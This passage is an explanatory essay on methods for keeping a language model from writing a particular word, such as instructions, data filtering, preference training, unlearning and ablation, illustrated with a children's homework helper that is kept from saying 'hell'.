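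Rana also tested whether the late layers cause the difference. For 250 prompts, the program copied the running total at the answer position from the run without the ban into the run with it, one layer at a time. Copying at layers 0 to 17 changed almost nothing, because later layers could still read the ban from other positions. At layer 26, copying raised the word's probability by 0.24 in successes, so the activity it replaced contained the suppression. In failures, copying lowered the probability by up to 0.15, so the activity with the ban made the word more likely than the activity without the ban did. The 250 prompts came equally from the five pressure bands, so failures at low pressure were over-represented.

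The model paid more attention to the banned word, such as "Paris", than to "Do not" in 90 per cent of failures, but it also did so in 93 per cent of successes, so this pattern can't be what makes a ban fail. The paper's first version sorted failures into types without checking how common each pattern was among successes. It also contained several calculation errors, and Rana reran every experiment for the current version.

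The results come from one small model, and the forced one-word answers made the bans unusually hard to obey. A model that must name the capital of France in one word without using "Paris" has no good answer. The homework helper can write "heck", rephrase the sentence or leave out the exclamation, so its failure rate should be much lower, although it may still rise with semantic pressure.

### White bears

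The psychologist Daniel Wegner and colleagues showed in 1987 that people told not to think of a white bear tend to think of it more. In *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025), Mann, Saxena and colleagues looked for the same effect in nine open models. They banned a word, added up to 1,024 tokens of other text, and measured the word's probability. They report that the ban made the word more likely, especially when the added text was on a related subject.

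Their main measure doesn't establish this. It compares the word's probability soon after the ban with its probability after the same ban and a long stretch of text, not with its probability without a ban. Some of the nine models, such as GPT-2, also weren't trained to follow instructions. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b showed little or no effect. Mann and colleagues trace the effect mainly to 15 to 20 attention heads, concentrated in the middle layers, whereas Rana found the decisive changes in the last layers, mostly in the feed-forward part. The models and measurements differ too much for us to tell which account is more general.

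A ban could also remove a word but leave the text about the same subject. Ramnauth and Scassellati tested this in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) with Llama-3.1-8B, using 17 concepts and 136 scenes, such as an arctic environment for "white bear". The model described each scene under five conditions, and they scored how close each description's meaning was to the concept.

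| Instruction about the concept | Outputs containing the word | Similarity to the concept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 0.275 |
| Include it | 48.3% | 0.395 |
| Do not mention it | 0% | 0.284 |
| Do not mention it, using a description instead of the name | 0% | 0.282 |
| Do not mention something unrelated | 12.3% | 0.299 |

The forbidden words disappeared, but the text was slightly closer to the forbidden idea than text written with no instruction. For example, when told not to mention self-harm, the model often wrote about crisis management and safety planning. In matched comparisons, the ban raised the text's similarity to the forbidden concept by 0.012, or 0.23 standard deviations, a small effect by the usual convention. Asking the model to include the concept raised the similarity by 0.120, ten times as much.

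The zeros in the table may be weak evidence that the bans worked, because Ramnauth and Scassellati excluded outputs that contained the forbidden word from their analysis of the bans. In the direct-ban group, 375 of 408 outputs remain. If all 33 missing outputs contained the word, the ban failed 8 per cent of the time, which is little better than giving no instruction.

The last row is another problem, because banning something unrelated, such as flowers, left the text closer to the concept than banning the concept itself did. Perhaps any extra instruction changes the text a little. The exclusions also complicate this comparison, because the other groups kept the outputs that contained the word, and those presumably scored higher.

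The researchers could also detect the banned concept in the model's internal activity, though overall less strongly than when they had asked for it. We would expect this if the model has to represent a concept to avoid it. The effect is weaker than in people, for whom banning a thought makes it stronger. A slight shift in meaning hardly matters to the company, which wants to remove "hell" and would accept "the underworld".

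### The em dash

The most famous ban that a model disobeyed was on em dashes. ChatGPT used so many that readers treated them as a sign of machine-written text, and it often kept using them after users told it to stop. When OpenAI released its GPT-5.1 model on 12 November 2025, Fidji Simo acknowledged the problem on the company's behalf in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*. Simo promised that custom instructions, the standing requests a user saves in ChatGPT's settings, would now persist through a conversation.

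Two days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that if users banned em dashes in their custom instructions, ChatGPT "finally does what it's supposed to do". Digital Trends cautioned that a request typed into the chat might still fail. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) describes a general improvement in following instructions, not a special rule for em dashes. In its example, a user asks for six-word replies. GPT-5 breaks the rule when answering the next question, while GPT-5.1 follows it.

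In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) measured how four models responded to such requests when writing essays. One version of the prompt asked for plain prose without markdown, the symbols that produce headings, lists and bold type. Another added "Do not use em dashes". The table gives em dashes per 1,000 words, rounded to one decimal place.

| Model | No restriction | No markdown | No markdown or em dashes |
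|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 11.5 | 8.2 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.7 | 4.8 | 1.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |

The samples were small, so the rates are rough, but the older and newer models clearly differ. Even when told directly not to use em dashes, GPT-4.1 used more of them than the average of 3.23 that Freeburg found in eight published essays by people.

An em dash is harder to suppress than "hell" because it can fit into almost any sentence. A ban that reduced its probability to one in a thousand at every token would still leave about one em dash per thousand tokens.

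### How well current models obey

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.7 Opus, on 36 kinds of rule that a program can check. When the only rule was to avoid a certain word, the models did so 98 per cent of the time. Across prompts with one to twelve rules, they avoided the word 90 per cent of the time, and adding more rules reduced compliance with this rule less than with almost any other. They avoided a given letter only about half the time, presumably because they process text as tokens, not letters.

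These results look far better than Rana's mainly because the task was easier. Vasileva's models wrote short texts on a topic and could choose other words, whereas Rana's model had to give one word and could not use the obvious one. The 98 per cent is also high partly because a particular word rarely comes up anyway.

A model is also more likely to break at least one rule when the system prompt contains many. Vasileva found that failures on different rules were nearly independent, so the chance of obeying all of them is roughly the product of the chances of obeying each one. A model that obeys each of ten rules 95 per cent of the time would obey all ten in only about 60 per cent of replies. GPT-5.5 obeyed every rule in fewer than half of its replies once there were seven rules, and 12 of the 15 models fell below half with three or fewer.

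The scope of a rule matters too. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models to draft documents and scored the drafts from 0 to 1. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 0.94 when each rule covered one section and 0.66 when the rules covered the whole text. Claude Fable 5's average fell from 0.88 to 0.65. A ban on "hell" covers the whole text, but these scores combine many kinds of rule, so they don't measure how well the models avoid banned words in particular.

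### Wording the instruction

Rana suggests naming a category instead of the word, such as "Do not mention any cities" instead of "Do not say Paris", but did not test this. For the homework helper, "Do not swear" would keep "hell" out of the instruction and might also cover "h3ll", "Hölle" and insults nobody had thought to list. However, the model may treat "hell" as acceptable because it is mild. Naming the word did not raise its probability for about 84 per cent of Rana's prompts, so the risk of backfiring is a poor reason to avoid naming it altogether. The company could start with the category and add the word if it still appears in tests.

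The instruction should also give the model something else to write, such as "heck" for an exclamation. Rana also suggests this kind of positive wording, again without testing it, but softmax gives a reason to expect it to help. In the five-token example, suppose the instruction raises the logit of " heck" by 3 and leaves the others unchanged. The probability of " heck" rises from 0.12 to 0.73, and that of " hell" falls from 0.70 to 0.21, even though its logit has not changed.

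Many current models can write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives them a chance to notice the rule and choose a different word. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026), a study of the word game Taboo, found that gpt-oss-20b kept to the rules in 97.4 per cent of its descriptions with reasoning and 72.2 per cent without. The gain was smaller in *The Instruction Gap* (2026), which counted 1,094 broken instructions for Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning and 1,202 without, a reduction of 9 per cent. Vasileva found no benefit from telling models to write a plan first, and only a modest one from asking them to check and revise their answers. If the helper reasons first, the company should hide the reasoning from the child, since it may well contain the word "hell".

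An instruction works well with a filter that rejects replies. In the earlier invented example about Dante's *Inferno*, the program needed 200 attempts on average to get a reply without the word. If an instruction kept the word out of half the replies, the program would need only two on average. But on some prompts, the model will keep using the word despite the instruction. When Vasileva gave models five attempts at each prompt, the improvement was only about two-fifths of what independent attempts would have produced, because the models tended to fail repeatedly on the same prompts. After a few rejected replies, the helper should switch to backtracking.

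## Training the model not to say the word

Bans, filters and instructions leave the model's parameters unchanged. To make the model itself less likely to write "hell", engineers have to change its training. They can remove the word from the pretraining text, or train the model afterwards to avoid it.

### Removing pages from the training text

A model that had never seen "hell" would be unlikely to write it. The makers of the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), a large collection of web pages, tried to keep ruder words out of it by discarding every page that contained any word on a public list, the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". The list was originally made to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions.

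Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared C4 with a version that skipped this step. The list had removed 8 per cent of the pages (about 30 million of 395 million) but 21 per cent of the text. On average, the removed pages were more than three times as long as those that stayed. We would expect this from a rule that rejects a whole page for one word, since a longer page is more likely to contain one.

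Much of the discarded text was harmless. Dodge and colleagues sorted a sample of 100,000 discarded pages into 50 groups by subject. Only 16 groups, containing 31 per cent of the pages, were largely sexual. Others covered medicine, science, law and politics. Among the identity terms they checked, the list was most likely to remove pages that mentioned a sexual orientation. They read a small sample of these removed pages and found that 36 per cent of those mentioning "gay" and 22 per cent of those mentioning "lesbian" were neither offensive nor sexual.

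The list also removed pages in some dialects far more often than in others. It discarded 42 per cent of the pages in African American English and 32 per cent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 per cent of those in white-aligned English. These figures may exaggerate the gap, because the dialect labels came from a statistical model trained on tweets, which may have treated swear words as a sign of dialect. Dodge and colleagues still recommend against using blocklists to build training sets. They add that a page can be hateful without containing any listed word.

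If a list of words used to filter training data included "hell", the filter would remove Dante, Sartre, most sermons on damnation and every page about the Norwegian village of Hell, but it would leave in text that spells the word "h3ll".

### Recognising rude language

The homework helper needs to understand some words that it should not write. A pupil who types "go to hell" is probably upset, and the helper should respond differently than it would to a question about the *Inferno*. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* reported in 2023 that filtering toxic text out of pretraining data made models less likely to produce such text but also worse at identifying it.

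Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, deliberately added toxic text to the training data. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of C4 text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a web forum known for abusive posts. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0 to 25 per cent. They then tried several ways of making each version less toxic.

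The table gives an automatic rater's toxicity scores, from 0 to 100, for replies to prompts designed to draw out toxic text. Steering means shifting the activity of chosen attention heads while the model writes.

| Treatment after pretraining | C4 only | With 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Further training on example replies | 28.0 | 25.8 |
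| Direct preference optimisation | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 13.3 | 7.1 |

Without any treatment, the 4chan text made the model more toxic. After every treatment in the table, the model that had seen 4chan was less toxic than the model that had not. The benefit of steering was greatest when 4chan made up about 10 per cent of the training text, and shrank with larger shares. Although C4 had already been filtered with the blocklist, a model trained only on C4 still scored 31.2 (first column), and telling it to be respectful made almost no difference.

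Li and colleagues attribute this to how models represent rare concepts. A model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. In a toy model, they found that the directions for rare patterns overlapped most with others, and that this overlap fell as the patterns became more common in the data. If the direction for toxicity overlaps with those for many harmless concepts, suppressing it damages those concepts too.

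The experiment used one small model and targeted toxicity, which is broader than a single word. Strong steering also made both versions noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. But the result gives the company a reason not to insist on a model trained without any rude language, particularly if it plans to control the model's behaviour later.

### Hiding single tokens

Engineers can also filter individual tokens out of training and keep the rest of the page. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested two ways of doing this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. In loss masking, the model reads the unwanted token as context, but the training program skips the loss for predicting it. In removal, the program also replaces the token with a blank marker, so the model never reads it.

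With loss masking, a page that contains "What the hell is going on" would still teach the model what follows "What the hell", but not that "hell" follows "What the". The model would learn what follows "What the" only from pages with other continuations, such as "What the heck". This is the closest a neural network comes to deleting the "hell" rows from an n-gram table. At every unmasked position, " hell" would be a wrong token, so training would push its logit down slightly and never up. The program would have to mask every token sequence that spells the word.

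Rathi and Radford tested the method on medical knowledge, not on rude words. They trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, using a separate classifier to mark medical tokens. When they removed those tokens, a model trained on unfiltered text could match their largest filtered models on medical text with about 1/7,000 of the computation. When they dropped whole documents instead, the figure was about 1/30. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, and one wrote that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. They kept their performance in subjects far from medicine and lost a little in biology.

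The filtered models could still learn to refuse. After training on examples, the models with token removal refused health questions twice as often as an unfiltered model, without refusing other questions noticeably more. This seems to contradict the finding that filtering makes toxicity harder to recognise, but Rathi and Radford suggest that the model only had to tell tokens it had trained on from tokens it had not. Toxic text mostly uses familiar words in an unfamiliar way, so a model can't recognise it by that difference. Their filtered models were also poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, both of which were missing from training.

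By the same reasoning, a helper trained without "hell" might learn to react to the word but have trouble telling an insult from a question about Dante. Loss masking should cause less trouble than removal, because the word stays in the model's input. But avoiding one mild word doesn't justify the cost of pretraining a new model with either method, and a company that rents its model can't control its pretraining. It is more practical to start with a model pretrained on text that includes the word and train it to stop writing it.

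### Penalising a token

Ordinary training rewards the correct token and lowers the others only as a side effect. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, added a penalty for tokens that the model should avoid:

loss = −log p(correct token) − α × log(1 − p(unwanted token))

The number α sets the strength of the penalty. If " hell" has a probability of 0.70 and α is 1, the penalty is −log 0.30, or 1.20. At a probability of 0.01, the penalty is only 0.01.

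They designed this method to stop repetition, so the unwanted tokens were ones that had already appeared in the text. When their model always chose the most likely next token, 43 per cent of its word sequences were repeats, compared with 0.5 per cent in human text. An engineer could put " hell" on the list of unwanted tokens instead.

The earlier five-token example shows an awkward side effect of the penalty. Suppose the training text reads "What the heck". The table gives the direction and strength of the push on each logit.

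| Token | Probability | Ordinary loss | With the penalty (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| " heck" (correct) | 0.12 | +0.88 | +1.16 |
| " hell" (unwanted) | 0.70 | −0.70 | −1.40 |
| " doctor" | 0.08 | −0.08 | +0.11 |
| " data" | 0.06 | −0.06 | +0.08 |
| " sign" | 0.04 | −0.04 | +0.05 |

The penalty doubles the downward push on " hell", as intended, but it also raises " doctor", " data" and " sign", which are wrong here. With α at 1, this happens whenever the unwanted token's probability is above one half, which is when the company most needs the penalty. *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022) criticises the method for this reason.

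Welleck and colleagues also developed a version that trains on the model's own writing. The model continues a passage, and the program penalises the tokens in any repeated phrase. This corrects mistakes the model actually makes, including ones that never appear in the training text. The method reduced repetition substantially in fewer than 1,500 training steps.

### Training on pairs

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, is a common method of preference alignment, the training stage that uses pairs of better and worse replies. It compares how far each reply's probability has moved from its starting value:

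loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(better) / p₀(better)) − log(p(worse) / p₀(worse))])

Here p is the probability of a reply under the model being trained, p₀ is its probability under the starting model, and σ again turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the better reply becomes more probable relative to the worse one. The larger β is, the closer the model stays to the starting model.

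Suppose the text so far is "What the", with " heck" as the better continuation and " hell" as the worse one. The softmax totals cancel, so the part in square brackets is the change in the gap between the two logits. Before training, " hell" leads by 1.76. If training moves the gap by 10 in favor of " heck", then " heck" leads by 8.24 and is nearly 3,800 times as likely. With β at 0.1, DPO would still push the two logits apart at more than half its original strength.

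The loss also doesn't depend on the other logits. Because tokens share almost all the model's parameters, a large change to the logits of two tokens can change many others. DPO can even lower the probability of the better reply, as long as the probability of the worse one falls further.

Paech and colleagues designed a method called final token preference optimisation (FTPO) to avoid these problems. Its training examples come from their backtracking sampler. Each time the sampler removes a listed phrase, the program records the text before it, the token that began it, and the reasonable alternatives to that token. In one example, a story begins "Once upon a time, Princess", the rejected token is "Elara", and the chosen tokens are "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde".

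The loss has three parts:

- For each chosen token, a penalty applies until its logit exceeds the rejected token's by a set margin, and then switches off.
- If the chosen and rejected logits move beyond a free allowance, a penalty grows with the square of the excess.
- For every other token in the vocabulary, a penalty grows with the square of any movement at all.

For the homework helper, an example might have " hell" as the rejected token after "What the" and " heck" as the only chosen one. With the default margin of 2, " heck" has to go from 1.76 behind " hell" to 2 ahead. If training did this only by lowering " hell", the word's probability would fall from 0.70 to about 0.05, and training would then stop lowering it. The aim is to make the word uncommon, not impossible, where there are good alternatives.

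Paech and colleagues trained Gemma-3-12B with both methods on the same pairs, using lists of 2,000 to 8,000 clichés to avoid. Other language models graded the writing.

| Method and list size | Listed patterns removed | Writing score (67.8 before) | Long-story score (51.3 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTPO, 2,000 | 92% | 68.9 | 47.5 |
| FTPO, 4,000 | 90% | 67.3 | 49.4 |
| FTPO, 8,000 | 83% | 67.5 | 52.3 |
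| DPO, 2,000 | 82% | 63.0 | 36.6 |
| DPO, 4,000 | 81% | 58.2 | 34.8 |
| DPO, 8,000 | 81% | 54.6 | 26.9 |

The paper summarises these results as 83 to 92 per cent suppression for FTPO, with writing quality within 1 per cent of the original, and 80 to 82 per cent suppression for DPO, with a quality loss of 6 to 15 points. In the table, DPO's loss is slightly smaller, at 5 to 13 points. FTPO's 1 per cent figure applies only to the general writing score. Its long-story score fell by 7 per cent with the shortest list.

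Further tests showed that FTPO's results depend heavily on its restraints. When the switch-off was effectively disabled, training removed 98 per cent of the listed patterns, but the writing score fell sharply to 20. The writing stayed good under much stronger penalties for moving the chosen and rejected logits, but training then removed only 56 per cent of the patterns. The larger Llama-3.3-70B was more easily damaged, so the researchers trained only its output layer, which meant that only 66 per cent of the patterns were removed.

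The main advantage of this training over backtracking is that it doesn't require a slow sampler afterwards. One word would probably be easier to suppress than thousands of clichés. But the best result in the table still left 8 per cent of the unwanted patterns in place, so the helper would also need an output filter.

### Searching for rare failures

Reward training has a different weakness. It can score only the replies that the model writes, so it can directly make a bad reply less likely only when the model happens to write one. Suppose the company gives a low score to any reply that contains "hell". Training would work quickly at first, but once the word appeared in only one reply in 10,000, the program would have to collect about 10,000 replies to find one example to correct.

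Zhao and colleagues, who compiled the list of swear-word tokens described earlier, developed a method called RePULSe to deal with this. It trains a second model to find bad replies that the first model could plausibly write. The second model aims for this distribution:

target probability of a reply ∝ p(reply) × exp(−b × reward)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", p is the first model's probability, and b controls how strongly the search favours low rewards. In an invented case with only two possible replies, a clean one has probability 0.9999 and reward 5, and a rude one has probability 0.0001 and reward −5. With b at 1, the rude reply makes up about 69 per cent of the target. The factor p(reply) keeps the search away from gibberish that the first model would never produce.

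Each round of training then has four steps:

1. The first model writes replies, and ordinary reward training adjusts it.
2. The second model writes replies that are likely to be bad.
3. The program weights those replies to correct for the difference between the second model's output and the target.
4. It lowers the first model's probability of writing them, and it trains the second model to match the target more closely.

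Zhao and colleagues first compared RePULSe with standard reward training in their two-token test with DistilGPT2. An automatic toxicity classifier provided the reward, and they used the swear-word list only to measure the result. Standard reward training quickly cut the probability of a listed word but then made little further progress. RePULSe kept reducing that probability to a much lower level, with almost the same average reward.

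The researchers also tried RePULSe on two chat models, the larger of which had a billion parameters and wrote replies of up to 100 tokens. It again produced fewer very bad replies at the same average quality. RePULSe needs about twice as many samples per training step, so they gave it half as many steps to keep the comparison fair. Its advantage shrank or disappeared when the models were still far from the end of their training. It is also unclear whether the second model could find enough failures in a large, well-trained chatbot, where failures are rare from the start.

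The company could use a simple string search as its scoring function, which would be more reliable than a toxicity classifier. It would also end up with a second model that specialises in swearing at children, which it would need to keep private.

### The goblins

Rewards can affect words that nobody meant to reward. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the clearest published case, explains why the company's models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins.

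After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen the word "goblin" a few times asked for it to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the release and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent, but this did not seem alarming at the time.

The increase with GPT-5.4 was larger, and this time OpenAI found a pattern. ChatGPT offered several personalities at the time, including one called Nerdy, whose system prompt asked for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of "goblin". Its rate of mentions per reply was about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT.

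A playful prompt could explain some of this, but not why the habit grew from one model to the next. OpenAI therefore took replies from reward training and compared those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with replies to the same tasks that contained neither. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the replies with these words in 76.2 per cent of the datasets examined. It had unintentionally favoured metaphors with creatures in them.

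The training program applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. Yet as the creature words became more common with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. The same parameters produce replies in both settings, so a change that training makes for one can easily carry over to the other. OpenAI also describes a feedback loop, in which engineers reuse the model's replies as examples for later training. The examples used for GPT-5.5 contained many uses of "goblin" and "gremlin", along with "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon", but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

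OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered those words out of its training data. These fixes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins even more often than GPT-5.4 had.

OpenAI fell back on an instruction in the system prompt of Codex, its coding tool. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* found the instruction there twice. The instruction bans mention of the six creatures and all other animals "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user’s query". OpenAI later published a short command for users who wanted to remove the instruction and let Codex talk about goblins again.

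As with "goblin", training may have accidentally increased how often ChatGPT says "delve". According to *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), Juzek and Ward found no evidence that the model's design, sampling method or pretraining text was responsible. Their results were consistent with training on human preferences being the cause, but they left the question open. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites a follow-up study of a Llama model that supports the link more directly.

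The effects of training a model not to say a word could spread in the same way. If the homework company penalises "hell" in chats with young children, the version it sells to teachers may start avoiding the word in lesson plans on Dante. Rewarding friendly alternatives could likewise make the helper use "heck" often in chemistry answers. The company would have to check for such changes in settings where it had not applied the penalty or reward.

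### Whether the word comes back

A model can still be able to write a word after training has made the word less probable. Li and colleagues cite earlier research which found that training against toxicity bypasses the machinery for toxic text but leaves it in place. Researchers in a field called unlearning try to go further by training a finished model to lose particular material, known as the forget set, while keeping its other abilities.

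One simple method reverses ordinary training to make the model worse at predicting the forget set. Another, RMU, trains the model so that its internal activity on the forget set resembles random noise. Researchers check whether the material is gone by briefly retraining the model and seeing how much returns.

A well-designed version of this test retrains the model on only part of the forget set, then tests it on the rest. The model can't learn the remaining facts from the retraining, so if it can state them again, they were probably still in its parameters. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Deeb and Roger in which more than 88 per cent of the supposedly forgotten knowledge came back.

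Later methods have mostly had the same problem. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) tested several on hazardous biology knowledge, and none withstood retraining. Nearly all of the lost performance returned within 200 training steps. *BLADE* (2026) introduces a method with much better forgetting scores than its rivals, but that method also became less effective when the researchers retrained the model on the forgotten material.

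The retraining text does not have to contain that material. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that harmless examples could bring forgotten answers back if they had the same sentence structure, even when they were about different people or things. Examples about the same subject in a different format did not bring the answers back.

*Spectral Unlearning* (November 2026) changes how the training program updates the parameters. It reports that, for every unlearning method it tried, less of the material returned when the model was retrained on a tenth of the forget set. The best version stayed close to a model that had never seen the material.

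Leaving material out of pretraining still seems to last longer than unlearning it afterwards. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their models on medical text until they matched an unfiltered model. At the largest size, the model that had unlearned medicine with RMU needed a thirteenth as much text as the model filtered by token removal. The RMU model had initially appeared to have less medical knowledge than the filtered models, but it recovered almost immediately.

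These studies mostly concern facts, and a common word is probably harder to remove than a fact, because a model that can spell "hello" and "shell" has most of what it needs to write "hell". The homework company also faces a different danger, because children using the helper can't retrain it, but the company might, for instance to add a new history course. That could weaken the suppression even if the course materials never mention hell. The method in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* suggests a remedy that takes little compute. A company that controls its own model could save the change that unlearning made to the parameters and reapply it after each round of training.

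## Finding and switching off the parts of the network that produce the word

A company that runs its own copy of a model can also change the network directly. Training a model not to write "hell" mostly leaves it able to do so, so an engineer might prefer to find the part that produces the word and switch it off. Researchers call this ablation, and it usually means setting the output of a neuron or an attention head to zero, then running the model as normal.

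People often reply that no single node in a neural network holds a word. This can be tested. If there were a node for "hell", switching it off would stop the model from writing the word and leave everything else it does unchanged. Several parts of a network come close to meeting one of these conditions, but finding one that meets both is much harder.

### The token's own vectors

The nearest candidates are the input and output vectors of the token " hell", which an engineer can find by the token's number.

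Setting the output vector to zero would give the token a logit of 0, which is an ordinary score, so the model could still produce it. In the five-token example, the probability of " hell" after "What the" would fall from 0.70 to about 0.015. Where the logit was negative, the word would become more likely. Suppose that after "Grease the tin and preheat the", the model gives " oven" a logit of 12 and nearly all the probability, and " hell" a logit of −6.4 (invented figures). Setting the vector to zero would then make " hell" about 600 times as likely, raising its probability from about one in a hundred million to about six in a million.

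To remove the token completely, the engineer has to leave it out of the softmax, which has the same effect and the same faults as a token ban.

Deleting the input vector would stop the model from reading the token, but the model could still write it. If a pupil typed "go to hell", the model would receive "go to" and a blank. Every token the model writes also becomes part of its input, so after writing "What the hell" it would have to continue from "What the" and a blank. In models that use the same vectors for input and output, deleting a token's input vector also deletes its output vector.

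The vectors for rude words also seem to point in similar directions, so whatever moves the model's state towards " hell" will probably also move it towards " damn". Evidence for this comes from *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, in which Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) averaged the vectors of five rude tokens and subtracted the average for five friendly ones, including "hello" and "thanks". The resulting direction worked about as well for making a model less toxic as one learned from more than half a million labelled comments.

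### Words made of several tokens

A model can represent a word that has no token of its own. Llama-2-7b's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into " n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which means "north" or "east". *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) studied how this model and Llama-3-8b represent words that are split this way.

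Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a model's internal vectors. Some probes predicted the token at the current position, and others predicted a token up to three positions earlier. The probes' accuracy dropped sharply in the early layers at the last token of a split word. The same happened at the last token of names such as "Star Wars", but not at other tokens. The researchers call this token erasure. Their explanation is that the model gathers the pieces at the last position and replaces them with a representation of the whole word or name.

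They then used the effect to look for such units in 500 Wikipedia articles. Each sequence of tokens got a higher score if the probes became worse at identifying the tokens inside it between layers 1 and 9, and a lower score if they also became worse at identifying tokens outside it. For Llama-2-7b, this produced about 1,800 sequences, of which 45 per cent were split words or names. But the method found fewer than 2 per cent of the split words in the articles. For Llama-3-8b, only 5 per cent of about 900 sequences were split words or names. That model's vocabulary is four times as large, and many of its sequences were longer phrases such as "gold medalists".

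Feucht and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. It comes from two models of the same family, and a probe can fail to find a token even when the information is still there. But the evidence fits the earlier finding that models read unusual tokenizations fairly well. A model that reads " hel" and "l" probably ends up with much the same internal representation as one that reads " hell".

Something similar may happen in reverse when a model writes. Feucht and colleagues mention earlier research on late-layer neurons that seem to turn a word back into tokens. Such a neuron might activate after " st" and make "rag" more likely to come next, so that the model can write "straggler". A model without the token " hell" could therefore still represent the word and spell it with other tokens.

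### Neurons and features

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they become active in several unrelated contexts, so switching off a neuron that is active for "hell" can affect more than that word. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* mentions an attempt to have GPT-4 write a short explanation of each of the 307,000 neurons in a GPT-2 model. Only 5,203 of the explanations, fewer than 2 per cent, accounted for more than half of the variation in a neuron's activity.

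A leading explanation is superposition, the overlap of directions that Li and colleagues saw in their toy model. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes a network as having more features than neurons, so each feature gets a direction in the internal activity instead of its own neuron. A space of 1,024 dimensions can hold only 1,024 directions at right angles to one another, but it can hold far more that are nearly at right angles. Two directions chosen at random in such a space typically have a cosine of about 0.03, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction. The network can therefore fit in many extra features, with a little interference between them.

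A sparse autoencoder is a separate, small network that tries to recover these directions. In the basic design, it takes a vector x of the model's internal activity and computes

fⱼ = max(0, wⱼ · x + bⱼ)

x̂ = Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ

where fⱼ is the strength of feature j, dⱼ is its direction and x̂ is an attempt to rebuild x from the features. Training reduces

|x − x̂|² + λ Σⱼ fⱼ

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector. The second penalises using many features at once, so each vector has to be the sum of a few of them. Researchers have used this method to split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, Hebrew text and legal language.

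Features could let the homework company suppress one sense of a word and keep another, which a list of tokens can't do. If a model has one feature for hell as a mild oath and another for hell as a place in religion, an engineer could turn down the first, and the model could still write about hell in essays on Dante. Researchers have tried turning features down in models that play Taboo.

A feature is a direction across many neurons, so there is no single component to remove, and turning the feature down affects any others that overlap with it. The sparse autoencoders used to find features learn to rebuild a model's activity, not how the model computes its output, so a feature that is reliably active when the model writes "hell" may have little to do with causing the word.

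### A word that is active before the model writes it

One way to check whether a feature matters is to change it and see what the model writes. Researchers at Anthropic did this in their study of rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku, part of Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues' *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They used a cross-layer transcoder, which, like a sparse autoencoder, breaks a model's computation into features.

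The first line of a couplet ended in "grab it", and the model ended the second with "starving rabbit". Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* reports that activity for words that rhyme with "grab it" appeared at the break between the lines, and that the model wrote the second line with "rabbit" already in place as its ending. Changing this activity changed what the model wrote. According to Anthropic, the researchers had guessed that the model wrote such lines word by word without much forethought.

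The result does not seem unique to Claude. *What's the Plan?* (2026) used simpler methods on many models and found that steering could change a model's rhyme, such as one in "-ight", or its answer to a question, such as "whale".

Ordinary grammar also requires a little of this planning. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* gives the example of asking Claude what you call someone who studies the stars. Claude answers "An astronomer", and to choose "An" over "A", it needs to have already selected a word that begins with a vowel.

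In the earlier couplet that rhymes "bell" with "hell", the model may therefore have activity for "hell" at the line break, when " hell" has almost no chance of being the next token. An engineer who suppressed the activity there might get a different and better line. But this activity exists only while the model is writing that poem. Removing the parts of the network that produce it would probably also affect "rabbit" and every other rhyme.

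### Neurons that promote curse words

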